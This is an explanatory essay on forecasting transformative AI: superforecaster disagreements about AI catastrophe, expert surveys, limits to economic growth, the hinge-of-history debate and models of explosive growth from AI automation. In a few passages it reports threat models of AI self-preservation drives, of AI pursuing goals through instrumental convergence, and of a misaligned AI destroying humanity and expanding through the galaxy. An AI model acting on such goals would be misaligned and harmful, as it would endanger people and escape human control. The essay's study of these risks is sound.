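Both groups expected powerful AI this century. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. They disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450. Three sceptics said never.

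Sceptics gave several reasons for expecting such a long delay. The last few per cent of tasks might be important and still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars. Robots might lag far behind software. People might also choose not to use powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive. The median sceptic thought this 20% likely by 2100, compared with 4% for the median concerned participant.

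The groups' forecasts were much closer when the organisers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over a thousand years. These were human extinction caused by AI, the loss of at least half the population, and a world in which the typical person rates their life below 4 out of 10.

| When AI causes one of these outcomes | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
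| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

(The columns don't add up exactly because each figure is a separate median.)

Much of the dispute is therefore about speed, but some of it is about how bad things would get. At the end of the project, the median estimates of existential catastrophe by 2100 differed by 20 points, or a factor of about 170. Including milder outcomes widens the gap before 2100 to 27 points but reduces the factor to less than five. Extending the period to a thousand years then shrinks the gap to 10 points and the factor to 1.3. The longer period accounts for all of the narrowing in points, while the milder outcomes account for most of the narrowing in the ratio.

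The groups remained far apart on whether AI would deliberately kill everyone by 2100, with the median concerned participant giving this a 12% chance and the median sceptic about 0.02%. Sceptics argued that an AI could have countless goals and that few would require human extinction. Concerned participants replied that an AI with almost any goal would want the resources people need. Yudkowsky and Soares give the same warning, which rests on an idea called *instrumental convergence*.

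Agreement about how fast the economy will grow would not settle the disagreement about catastrophe. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, and the median sceptic gave 2%. But ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four saw no effect. Such growth would mean that AI had become extremely powerful, but also that people had controlled it well enough to get rich. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper about AI debates on a podcast, separates factual disagreements from causal, definitional and moral ones. The 22 participants disagreed both about whether the growth would happen and about what it would mean.

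Moral disagreement seems to have mattered less. Several sceptics thought their own estimates were worryingly high, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

### Different starting points

Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics started from the facts that humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years and that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from what happened to other animals when humans arrived, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents. To them, the extraordinary claim was that people would survive alongside something much smarter.

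A concerned participant with the alias Teshi pointed out that the choice to treat survival or extinction as the default determines which outcome needs explaining. If extinction requires four separate things to go wrong, each with a 50% chance, its probability is about 6%. If survival instead requires four separate things to go right, each with a 50% chance, the probability of extinction is about 94%. People can therefore be equally unsure about every step and still reach opposite conclusions.

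The groups also trusted different kinds of evidence. Concerned participants were more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while sceptics wanted evidence of AI actually doing something dangerous. This explanation has fairly direct support. Three sceptics named the long chain of steps needed for extinction as their biggest disagreement with the other group, and the two groups' cruxes differed as you would expect if the explanation were right. But Rosenberg and colleagues inferred it from what 22 people wrote about one subject. Nobody in the project tested whether the sceptics would also distrust long arguments about, say, economics or medicine, or whether trusting such arguments makes forecasts better or worse.

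### Do sceptics know the arguments?

Many AI experts have never studied the arguments for AI risk as closely as the project's sceptics did. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training, publications or professional experience in machine learning, about two thirds of them academics.

Respondents' opinions formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future AI would have no goals of its own, that people could always switch it off, and that others exaggerated the risk of catastrophe. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and to want developers to be more cautious. But many respondents held a mixture of views. For example, 77% of the whole sample agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about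 catastrophic risks, although 43% thought such risks were overstated.

Many respondents did not know basic ideas from AI safety. Instrumental convergence is central to the case for AI risk, but 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. Even the alignment problem was no more than a name to 33%. (Field's abstract states that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but the detailed results imply that at least 37% knew a little about it.)

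The least worried respondents also knew the least about these ideas. As in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, it isn't clear which causes which. Some of the pattern comes from the safety researchers in the sample, who know the arguments and are worried about AI. Most of them came through a single AI safety fellowship.

The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration studied the arguments for weeks and stayed sceptical, which is a reason to doubt that knowledge alone would produce agreement. But the organisers had picked people who were still sceptical after the 2022 tournament. A machine-learning researcher who has never heard the arguments might be easier to persuade. Ignorance could explain some of the disagreement among AI experts in general, even though it explains little of it among people who have debated the subject at length.

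### Careers, money and friends

People's jobs could also shape their opinions. Field asked people to rate the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.6, academics 3.3 and people in industry 3.6. An obvious cause is that people who already worry about these risks are more likely to become safety researchers. That can explain why the professions differ, but not why people from different professions fail to persuade each other when they talk.

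There is less evidence that financial incentives explain the disagreement. Industry respondents were the most eager to build AGI quickly, and 36% wanted it as fast as possible. But academics, who usually have less money at stake, were almost as likely as industry respondents to call the risks overstated. Industry respondents were also the least likely of the three groups to think that safety work wastes time, the opposite of what you would expect if they were defending their employers' profits. None of these comparisons is precise, because there were only 18 industry respondents and ten safety researchers.

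The livelihoods of the project's superforecasters did not depend on AI being safe, so incentives are a poor explanation for their scepticism. Safety researchers do have an incentive to see AI as dangerous, because their field would lose much of its funding if everyone stopped worrying. A better test of the role of incentives would be to check whether people's estimates change after they move between universities, AI companies and safety organisations.

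There is more evidence that people are influenced by those they already trust. For each group, the most informative crux with an answer by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If at least three of five named alignment researchers had halved their estimates, the median concerned participant would have gone from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic would not have moved. One sceptic explained that these researchers "seem to think very differently to me", so their change of mind might not be a reason to change one's own. Sceptics would have been most influenced by other superforecasters.

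The game theorist Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people can't disagree if they start with the same beliefs and know each other's conclusions. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains that this result may not apply in practice because real people often start with different beliefs. The two groups clearly did. They also doubted each other's reasoning, so hearing the other side's number gave them little reason to change their own.

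This kind of stubbornness also occurs in other fields. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, scholars who had worked with their opponents were asked whether anyone's beliefs had changed. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none and 41% gave a more complicated answer. They rarely abandoned their original theories.

Rosenberg and colleagues think trust in peers' judgement is a more likely explanation for their results than social pressure. If people whose judgement you respect change their minds, they have probably learned something that would persuade you too. But the study could not rule out that participants also wanted to agree with their friends and colleagues. Researchers could test this by showing people new evidence without telling them how their peers had reacted to it.

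## Is there any long-run future that would not be very unusual?

The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly. Holden Karnofsky thinks this is the wrong place to start. He argued in two 2021 essays that every long-run future people can describe would be very strange, including those that sound cautious. If he is right, you can't reject a forecast about AI just because it sounds strange.

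His argument has seven steps:

1. The world economy grows by a few per cent a year, far faster than in almost all of history.
2. Even growth of 2% a year can't continue for another 10,000 years.
3. Growth must therefore speed up until it reaches some limit, slow down, or end in a collapse.
4. Whichever happens, people alive today live in one of the fastest-growing periods there will ever be.
5. Humanity or its descendants, which might be digital, will spread through the galaxy soon, much later or never.
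6. If they ever do, people alive today live near the very beginning of that expansion.
7. If they never do, something must stop every future generation, and it would be strange to feel sure of that now.

Karnofsky argues for steps 1 to 4 in *This Can't Go On* and for steps 5 to 7 in *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*.

### Why growth can't go on

An economy that grows by 2% a year doubles about every 35 years. After 8,200 years, it would have multiplied by:

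1.02^8200 ≈ 3 × 10^70

That is a 3 followed by 70 zeros. Karnofsky estimates that the Milky Way contains at most about 5 × 10^69 atoms. He takes a high estimate of the galaxy's mass and assumes that it is all hydrogen, the lightest atom. The economy would then have to produce about six times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. Nobody could fetch atoms from another galaxy, because even light could not reach one in 8,200 years.

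A lower growth rate only delays the problem. At 1% a year, the economy would reach the same size in about 16,300 years, which is still very short compared with the roughly one billion years that the Earth will remain habitable.

Some readers told Karnofsky that creativity could keep raising the quality of life without using more material, an objection he takes up in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*. The objection has some support, since American output grew by about 50% in twenty years without any increase in energy use, as MacAskill notes in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020). But if growth continued for 8,200 years, whatever people did with a single atom would have to be worth several times everything the world now produces. Karnofsky accepts that this is imaginable but says it would transform human life far more than anything in history has, so even this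 defense of steady growth leads to an extremely strange future.

Energy use would reach its limits sooner. Karnofsky cites a calculation that energy use growing by 2.3% a year would pass the output of all the stars in the galaxy within 2,500 years. According to Scientific American's *Growth Has an Expiration Date*, the heat from continued growth in energy use would make the Earth's surface hot enough to boil water in a little over 400 years, whatever the energy source.

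If growth speeds up instead, perhaps because AI takes over research, it will reach the limits sooner. An economy that doubled every year could do so for at most about 250 years, and one that doubled every month for at most 20 years. If growth slows down for good, the last couple of centuries and the next few will have been the fastest-growing in history. And if civilisation collapses, this could be one of its last centuries. Karnofsky concludes that this century will probably be among the 80 or so fastest-growing ever, because today's growth can last only about 82 more centuries. The exception would be a future in which civilisation repeatedly collapses and grows back.

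### Soon, much later or never

Karnofsky thinks there is a good chance that AI will lead, within this century, to technology that lets civilisation expand through the galaxy. People alive today would then be among the first of an enormous number of people who will ever live. As far as anyone can tell, ours would be the first civilisation to fill the galaxy in the universe's nearly 14 billion years, and it would have started at just one of the galaxy's hundreds of billions of stars. Karnofsky admits that this sounds like a delusion of grandeur, and says that thought kept him sceptical for years.

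Even someone more cautious, who expects expansion to take 100,000 years with many civilisations rising and falling along the way, believes that we live at the very start of the galaxy's settlement, relative to the history of the universe. On a chart of that history 1,000 pixels wide, each pixel would cover about 14 million years, so 100,000 years would take up less than a hundredth of a pixel.

Humanity may also never settle the galaxy. Lasting settlements around other stars may be impossible, people may not want them, or humanity may die out first. Karnofsky thinks such possibilities are more than 50% likely in total, but would find it strange to call them overwhelmingly likely. Some of them are also strange. For example, if aliens already control the galaxy and are hiding, they must be leaving the energy of every star we can see unused. And human extinction would not guarantee an empty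 galaxy, because a misaligned AI that destroyed humanity could spread through the galaxy itself.

In the interview *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, Karnofsky adds that even if people stay on Earth forever, we are living through their one brief burst of scientific and economic progress. He also finds it odd to rule out a galactic civilisation so soon after people built the first computers and spacecraft.

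Karnofsky describes two situations that would have been ordinary. We might have been born into a galaxy that was already full, or into a world where space travel and computers seemed impossible. Instead, the galaxy looks empty and expansion looks feasible. This is close to the *Fermi paradox*, the puzzle of why we see no aliens despite the many stars they could come from. Karnofsky favours the explanation that intelligent life is extremely rare. If astronomers found signs of it elsewhere in the galaxy, he would become much more doubtful about expansion, because whatever had stopped the aliens from spreading would probably stop us too.

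### Unusual on what scale?

Karnofsky calls our place in history "wild" if expansion happens, but if it never happens, he applies the word to being certain of that today. Someone who thinks there is a 70% chance that nobody ever settles the galaxy is not certain. "Probably never" is a fairly ordinary view, and Karnofsky holds a version of it himself, with an estimate of more than 50%. Only the argument about growth implies that people with this view live in an unusual time.

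People living in that time may not find it unusual. If growth is 2% a year now and halves every century, the economy would level off at about 18 times its present size. A person born today would see growth fall to about 1.1% over an 80-year life, which would be disappointing but hardly wild. Such a slowdown is plausible. MacAskill cites evidence that growth in the most advanced economies is already slowing, and forecasts that falling birth rates will slow it further.

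Karnofsky knows that many readers respond to his calculation by saying the question can wait a few thousand years. In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, he explains that he tries to look at history as an observer billions of years old would. That is a reasonable way to think about the fate of a species. But people choosing careers and governments passing laws plan over years or decades, so it matters a great deal to them whether a change comes in 2050 or in the year 9000.

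We could also live in an unusual era without living through its turning point. If today's growth must end within 82 centuries and is equally likely to end in any of them, the chance that it ends in this one is 1 in 82, or about 1.2%. The limits to growth give only a latest possible date for the change, so someone who thinks it will come in our lifetimes needs other evidence.

### Is it suspicious to live at a decisive time?

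The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history". People who agree usually have one of two stories in mind. In the *time of perils* story, humanity has invented weapons that could destroy it but has not yet learned to control them, and it will be much safer if it survives the next few centuries. In the *value lock-in* story, a new technology, probably superintelligent AI, will let whoever controls it make their values permanent.

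MacAskill argued against the hinge claim in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019). He called a time influential if someone who cares about the long-run future could do a lot of good then by spending a given amount of resources directly, rather than saving them for later. Influence in this sense depends partly on what people know at the time, so a time when a hunter-gatherer could have changed all of history but had no way to know it would not count as influential.

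He then asked how likely it is, before looking at any evidence, that this century is the most influential. Suppose civilisation has a 1 in 10,000 chance of lasting a trillion years. That chance alone adds 100 million years, or a million centuries, to the expected length of the future. If each century is equally likely to be the most influential, the probability that it is this one is 1 in a million.

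Raising this probability to 10% means moving the odds from 1:999,999 to 1:9, which takes evidence about 110,000 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. For comparison, MacAskill notes that a medical trial that just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance favours its hypothesis by about 3 to 1, and that 100 to 1 counts as decisive. The case that we live at the hinge of history consists mostly of informal arguments about the future.

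People are sometimes right to accept very unlikely things on weak evidence. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is astronomically improbable, yet you believe your eyes when you see one. But if the cards come out in perfect order, you suspect that nobody shuffled them. MacAskill thinks that seeming to live at the hinge of history is like seeing the perfect order, because people are bad at judging how important their own time is, which is another good explanation for why it seems true. More than two thousand years ago, the Chinese philosopher Li Si told the ruler of Qin that his chance to unify the world was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

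Suppose one century in every hundred looks decisive to the people living in it. Out of a million centuries, 10,000 would look decisive and only one would be the most influential. Seeing that ours looks decisive would then raise the probability that it is the most influential from 1 in a million to about 1 in 10,000. After considering other evidence, MacAskill put the probability between 0.1% and 1%, a range he called "very made-up and very unstable".

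### Is the starting probability too low?

Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, objected in the comments on MacAskill's post that early centuries should get more of the probability, because extinction or value lock-in can't happen in a later century if it has already happened in an earlier one. Ord used a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If something hasn't happened in *n* periods, the rule gives a chance of 1/(*n* + 2) that it happens in the next one. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries, so under this rule the chance of such an event in this century is 1 in 2,002.

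Ord prefers to count lives instead of years. About a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so the next century counts as about a twentieth of human history so far, and the chance is about 5%. He also gives a version of the rule that halves both figures.

MacAskill replied that Laplace's rule gives absurd answers to similar questions. By this rule, the first human should have been 50% sure of being the strongest person who would ever live, even while expecting billions of descendants. If there were only ever going to be three people, the rule would leave a 25% chance that none of them was the most influential, even though one of them must be. Ord answered that he would apply the rule to superlatives only where an early event rules out later ones or where nobody knows how many people there will be. He also objected that MacAskill's starting probability made extinction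 in the next century look almost impossible before anyone had examined the risks.

Ord and MacAskill were partly answering different questions. Ord's 5% is the chance that a pivotal event happens this century, whereas MacAskill's 1 in a million is the chance that people can do more good now than at any other time. A pivotal event could happen when nobody can influence it. Ord's figure is therefore more relevant to predicting what will happen, and MacAskill's to deciding whether to spend your money now or save it.

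Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that MacAskill changed the claim. Parfit thought the present was decisive because humanity might not survive. In MacAskill's later version, we are among the most influential people in a civilisation that *will* spread to the stars. If we knew that, we would know that humanity survives, and preventing extinction would not be urgent.

Taking the possibility of extinction into account changes the starting probability enormously. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this century is the last and a 90% chance that there will be a million centuries, counting this one. The average number of centuries is about 900,000, so it is tempting to say that this one has a 1 in 900,000 chance of being the most influential. But the right method is to work out the probability in each case and then average the results:

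10% × 1 + 90% × 1/1,000,000 ≈ 10%

If this century is the last, it is automatically the most influential of those that remain. Using the population figures from MacAskill's later paper, Mogensen finds that a 10% chance of extinction makes the starting probability at least thirteen orders of magnitude higher than MacAskill's.

The calculation shows that you can't use the possible length of the future to argue that extinction is unlikely. It doesn't show that the present is decisive, because it assumed the 10% chance of extinction. MacAskill's objection still applies to people who think humanity will probably survive for a very long time *and* that this century will settle how that time goes.

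Even those people know something about where they are in history, and MacAskill accepts that this should change the estimate a lot. Humanity still lives on one planet, where almost anyone can contact anyone else instantly, and a given sum of money is a larger share of the world's resources than it would be in a civilisation spread across many stars. People are also inventing things quickly, so they are more likely to invent whatever technology turns out to matter most.

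MacAskill considers this fast progress the best argument for the hinge claim. Very fast growth is possible for only 10,000 years or so. If you think there is a 10% chance that the most influential time is one of very fast growth, you should give at least a 10% chance to its falling within that period. Sharing that 10% equally among the period's 100 centuries gives each a 1 in 1,000 chance. So the fast progress, which anyone can check, makes the claim a thousand times more likely than the original 1 in a million. But MacAskill points out that it gives no reason to choose this century over the others in that period.

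MacAskill also makes an argument that doesn't depend on a starting probability. He thinks people have become more influential over time because they know more. In 1600, educated Europeans believed that witches could summon storms, and they would probably have spent money badly if they had tried to improve the distant future. People in 2300 will presumably know much more than we do. They could also have more money, since savings that earn 5% a year after inflation would grow about 17,000-fold in 200 years.

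Mogensen replies that this argument implies people today are more influential than everyone before them, which would be very unlikely by MacAskill's own method. The claim that earlier people have less influence is also odd, since they shape the world that later people inherit. MacAskill avoids this by leaving out what people achieve through investment, but his line between investment and direct spending is unclear. He counts recruiting more altruists as investment but seems to count changing a society's values as direct spending. Greater knowledge is also useful only to people who still have a choice. If an AI system locks in the world's values in 2080, the people of 2300 can't use their wisdom to change them.

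MacAskill has since moved towards the view he criticised. He told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that, in his informal comparison, people who reason from how a particular thing works had done better on Covid, solar power and AI than people who expect broad trends to continue. He also argued that spending on AI can grow from a tiny share of the economy to a large one only once, so the next five to ten years should bring unusually fast progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which he co-wrote, considers AI that could bring a century of technological progress in a few years.

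The comparison is weak evidence, because MacAskill kept no formal score and may remember the striking successes best. He acknowledged that superforecasters tend not to share his view. But the point about spending on AI, unlike the limits to growth, gives a reason to expect rapid change in this decade in particular.

### Danger now and safety later

The philosopher David Thorstad questions the time of perils story in *High risk, low reward*. He shows that when the risk of extinction is high, reducing it is enormously important only if the risk later becomes very low. Many people assume that a high risk is enough.

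Suppose every century is equally valuable and has a 20% risk of extinction. Humanity would then survive four centuries on average. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, raises the chance of surviving it by two percentage points. Surviving it is worth five centuries, this one and an average of four more, so the expected gain is 2% of five centuries, or a tenth of a century. If the risk is 2% per century instead, cutting this century's risk by a tenth adds only 0.2 points, but survival is worth 50 centuries, so the expected gain is the same.

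The same cut can be worth much more if the danger is temporary. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and then falls to 0.1%, the cut is worth about 16 centuries, or about 160 if the risk falls to 0.01%. But if the dangerous period lasts for 50 centuries, the cut is worth only about a tenth of a century, because humanity will almost certainly die out before the period ends.

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far or so soon. If new technology has made the world dangerous, newer technology could make it more dangerous. Some writers expect humanity to become wiser, but he finds them vague about how this would happen. Others expect richer societies to spend more on safety, as they often do on reducing pollution. But this would reduce the risk only if they spent the money well, and safety technology can be dangerous too. For example, a system for deflecting asteroids away from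 the Earth could also deflect them towards it.

Settling other planets would protect humanity from some disasters, such as asteroid impacts, but MacAskill points out that it would offer little protection from a hostile superintelligence, which could follow people there.

Thorstad deliberately leaves out one route to safety, in which AI puts civilisation under the control of a single system able to manage all the other risks. This is a large omission because many people who think this century is decisive rely on something like it. His argument still applies to them, because anyone who thinks both that extinction is a serious risk now and that humanity has billions of years ahead must explain what will make the world thousands of times safer.

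### How much evidence would be enough?

The amount of evidence needed to support a forecast of powerful AI depends greatly on the claim and on the starting assumptions, although the debate about the hinge of history can make the evidence needed seem almost impossible to get.

| Claim about this century | Starting probability | Evidence needed to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|
| It is the most influential of a million centuries, knowing nothing about where it falls | 1 in 1,000,000 | 110,000 to 1 |
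| It is the most influential, with a 10% chance that the most influential is one of 100 fast-growing centuries | 1 in 1,000 | 110 to 1 |
| A one-off pivotal event happens in it (Ord, counting centuries) | 1 in 2,002 | 220 to 1 |
| A one-off pivotal event happens in it (Ord, counting lives) | 1 in 20 | 2 to 1 |
| Today's growth ends in it, if each of 82 centuries is equally likely | 1 in 82 | 9 to 1 |

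The starting probabilities are all debatable, and the gap between Ord's two figures shows how much can depend on whether you count years or people. But a forecast that AI will transform the economy by 2060 is much more like the last claim in the table than the first. It could be right even if the year 2300 turns out to matter more. MacAskill's 110,000 to 1 is a serious obstacle only to the claim that nobody in the future will have as much influence as we do.

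Karnofsky's argument about growth shows that endless steady growth is not a safe default. It doesn't show that every alternative is wild, because a slow levelling-off would seem ordinary to everyone who lived through it. It also doesn't make fast change more likely than slow change. Someone who starts with a 1 in 82 chance that today's growth will end this century would still need evidence favouring that outcome by about 81 to 1 to think it as likely as not. That evidence has to come from what AI can do and how economies respond to it.

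## Could such a change come within a lifetime?

A child born in 2026 will be 74 in 2100. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, put the chance that AI brings explosive growth by then at about even. They call growth explosive if world output in one year is at least 30% above its previous record, which rules out recoveries from a slump. At that rate, output would double every 2.6 years. Most economists forecast far more ordinary growth. Much of the dispute is about what happens when machines can do most, but not all, of an economy's work.

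### How AI could speed up growth

Economists trace most long-run growth to new ideas, from better seeds to better software. Ideas raise output, and for most of history extra output fed more people, some of whom had further ideas. That loop broke in the late nineteenth century, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children. AI could restore it, because a company can spend extra income on more AI workers and copy the best ones.

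Growth models usually describe research with an equation like this:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ / A^φ

A is the level of technology, meaning how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and machinery. R is research effort. λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort speeds up research. It is 1 if doubling the effort doubles the speed, and lower if researchers duplicate each other's work. φ (phi) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology improves, and c is a constant.

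If research effort stays the same, growth fades because A, in the denominator, keeps rising. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate of about 0.32 for λ/φ in the American economy. At that value, each time technology doubles, it takes nearly nine times as much research effort to keep improving it at the same rate.

AI would also change the share of production that depends on inputs a country can produce. If a country doubles all of those inputs, including its research effort, output eventually rises by a factor of 2^(β + 0.32), where β (beta) is that share. Today β is about a third, because a country can build machines but not workers. If AI and robots could do all the work, β would be about 1.

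| What the country can build | β | Doubling it multiplies output by | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines only | 0.33 | 1.6 | Fades, unless the population grows |
| Machines and some AI workers | 0.68 | 2 | Steady |
| Machines and AI workers for every job | 1 | 2.5 | Accelerates |

In the last row, the country gets back more than it put in, so it can afford the next doubling sooner.

AI workers might be enough to cause explosive growth even without new ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that, at 2023 prices, about $15,000 of hardware and electricity could match the computation of one human brain. If AI software were as efficient as the brain and society saved a fifth of its income, output could grow by 30% a year. But estimates of the brain's computation are very uncertain, and if the true figure is ten times higher, explosive growth looks unlikely at those prices. Their calculation also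 leaves out the cost of robots.

### When AI improves AI

AI companies might not have to wait for the wider economy. If AI did all the research on AI software, each improvement would let a company run more or better AI researchers on the same chips.

Suppose each doubling of software quality doubles the research workforce, but takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes 9 and the third less than 7. If each doubling instead takes three times as much work as the one before, the first three take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows.

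Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that the first case is more likely, because AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, also account for the money a larger economy can spend on research. In their simulation, fully automating software research and automating only 5% of work elsewhere leads to infinite growth within six years. Real growth would hit some limit first, so this result shows only how strong the feedback loop is under their assumptions.

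Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises the serious difficulty that twice as many researchers may not get twice as much done, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. If doubling the workforce gets only 1.4 times as much work done, the doublings in the first example take 12, 12.9 and 13.8 months, so the acceleration disappears. Ord also points out that self-improving AI could make important progress without its growth ever becoming explosive.

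### Has growth sped up before?

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fitted a growth model to estimates of world output over many millennia. He found that growth tended to speed up as the economy got larger, and estimated that each doubling of output since 10,000 BCE raised the growth rate by very roughly 46%. Projected forward, his model gives a 50% chance that world output will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2043 (Tom Davidson, *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*).

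Ben Garfinkel questioned this reading of history in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). Growth may have jumped a few times for separate reasons, such as the start of farming and the Industrial Revolution, leaving no smooth curve to project. Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether the growth rate rises in exact proportion to output, but growth still accelerates if the rate rises more slowly.

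The early data are too poor to settle the matter. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) explains how the economist Brad De Long produced one of the two main sets of figures. He measured how income and population were related in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, then used that relationship to infer earlier incomes from earlier populations. Many of those population figures are rough guesses. Using his income estimates to show that larger populations made people richer is also partly circular, because he assumed a link between population and income to produce them.

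The reliable data show no acceleration. Charles Jones points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that American growth has stayed close to 2% a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electricity, antibiotics and the internet. Davidson thinks the growth models can explain this. If ideas get harder to find and the population grows at a steady rate, economic growth should be steady too. His report *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) argues that the same theory accounts for the earlier acceleration, when higher output still led to a larger population.

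So there is no strong evidence for the loop in the older figures, or against it in the recent stability. Karnofsky calls the fit reasonable but ambiguous in *A note on historical economic growth*, on the blog Cold Takes.

### The work that AI can't do

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI learns to do 90 days' worth of the work instantly. The other tasks still take 10 days, so the whole project goes ten times faster:

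1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10

Making the AI better at the first 90% of tasks won't help any further. Economists call the remaining tasks *weak links*. Jones observes that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive.

But the people who did the first 90% of the work are now free. If they all move to the remaining tasks, ten times as many people work on those, and the project might take one day instead of ten. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate the same hundredfold gain for a whole economy, assuming that AI is infinitely productive at the tasks it automates. They admit that nobody knows how many tasks would resist automation.

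The answer also depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how well more of one task can make up for less of another. At 0.5, tasks combine as the days do in this example. At zero, the scarcest task determines total output, so doing more of any other task adds nothing.

| If AI does 90% of tasks instantly | Freed workers stay idle | Freed workers do the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
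| Elasticity 0.5 | 10 times the output | 100 times |
| Elasticity 0.3 | 2.7 times | 27 times |

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) use an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3 and consider what would happen if AI became infinitely productive at all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of the American economy. Output would rise by only 19%, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary of Jones's argument. That figure assumes nothing else changes. If everyone freed from cognitive work were equally good at the remaining jobs, the gain would be about 78%, which would add almost three percentage points to annual growth if spread over 20 years. The actual gain would probably be in between, since some accountants could become nurses or electricians but many could not.

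Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which AI keeps removing weak links and some of the extra output pays for research. If automation continues at its historical pace, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In this faster scenario, the model's incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

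Their results rely on asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in each period, a measurement they call heroic. If automation happened half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than workers falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. That makes the exact dates in the simulations hard to trust.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces most of the dispute to weak links. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor accepts much of Jones's reasoning but expects automation to come sooner, and so expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. Jones and Tonetti's faster case also has growth reaching several times today's rate within 15 years, so weak links alone don't rule out a transformation within a lifetime. They do make it much less likely while people still have to do a large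 share of the work.

### Adoption, laws and experiments

Companies may take decades to reorganise around AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Rinehart (2026), in testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, cited the slow spread of tractors and factory electricity. One reply is that new firms don't have to reorganise, and can take customers from old ones. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each be worth $10 billion. The median expert gave this an even chance of happening by the end of 2032. Such companies would show that a business can avoid slow adoption, though this would be harder for a hospital or a power company than for a software firm.

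Governments could also restrict AI by limiting large training runs, or by requiring a person to supervise AI in courts and hospitals, which would make human supervision a weak link. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because a country that held back would give up enormous wealth and military power. They compare AI to the machines of the Industrial Revolution. England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers got both out, and by the 1840s the government had given up. This shows how hard it is to keep a technology from other countries, but it is weaker evidence that a government couldn't limit one at home. Erdil and Besiroglu also concede that large, visible AI failures could scare people into acting.

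Physical experiments, such as the drug trials that Narayanan and Kapoor mention, would also hold AI back. If waiting for experiments takes up a fifth of the time needed to develop a product, AI can't make development more than five times faster. But a delay doesn't have to limit how much gets done. If a drug trial takes ten years and AI allows companies to run a hundred times as many trials, patients wait ten years and then get a hundred times as many drugs (assuming enough volunteers, laboratories and good candidates). Erdil and Besiroglu find that if new investment takes a few years to pay off, growth in their model falls only slightly. The objection is stronger for research in which each experiment depends on the last, and for inputs that nobody can multiply quickly, such as land and energy.

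### What economists and AI experts forecast

Karger and colleagues, who include researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, put these questions to 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the participants spent an average of eight hours forecasting the American economy in 2030 and 2050. They forecast what they expected to happen, and also what would happen if AI progress by 2030 were slow, moderate or rapid. In the rapid case, AI does most cognitive and physical tasks better than people, and as cheaply and reliably as people do them now.

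The table gives median forecasts of annual growth, averaged over the five years before each date.

| Group | 2030, overall | 2030, rapid AI | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
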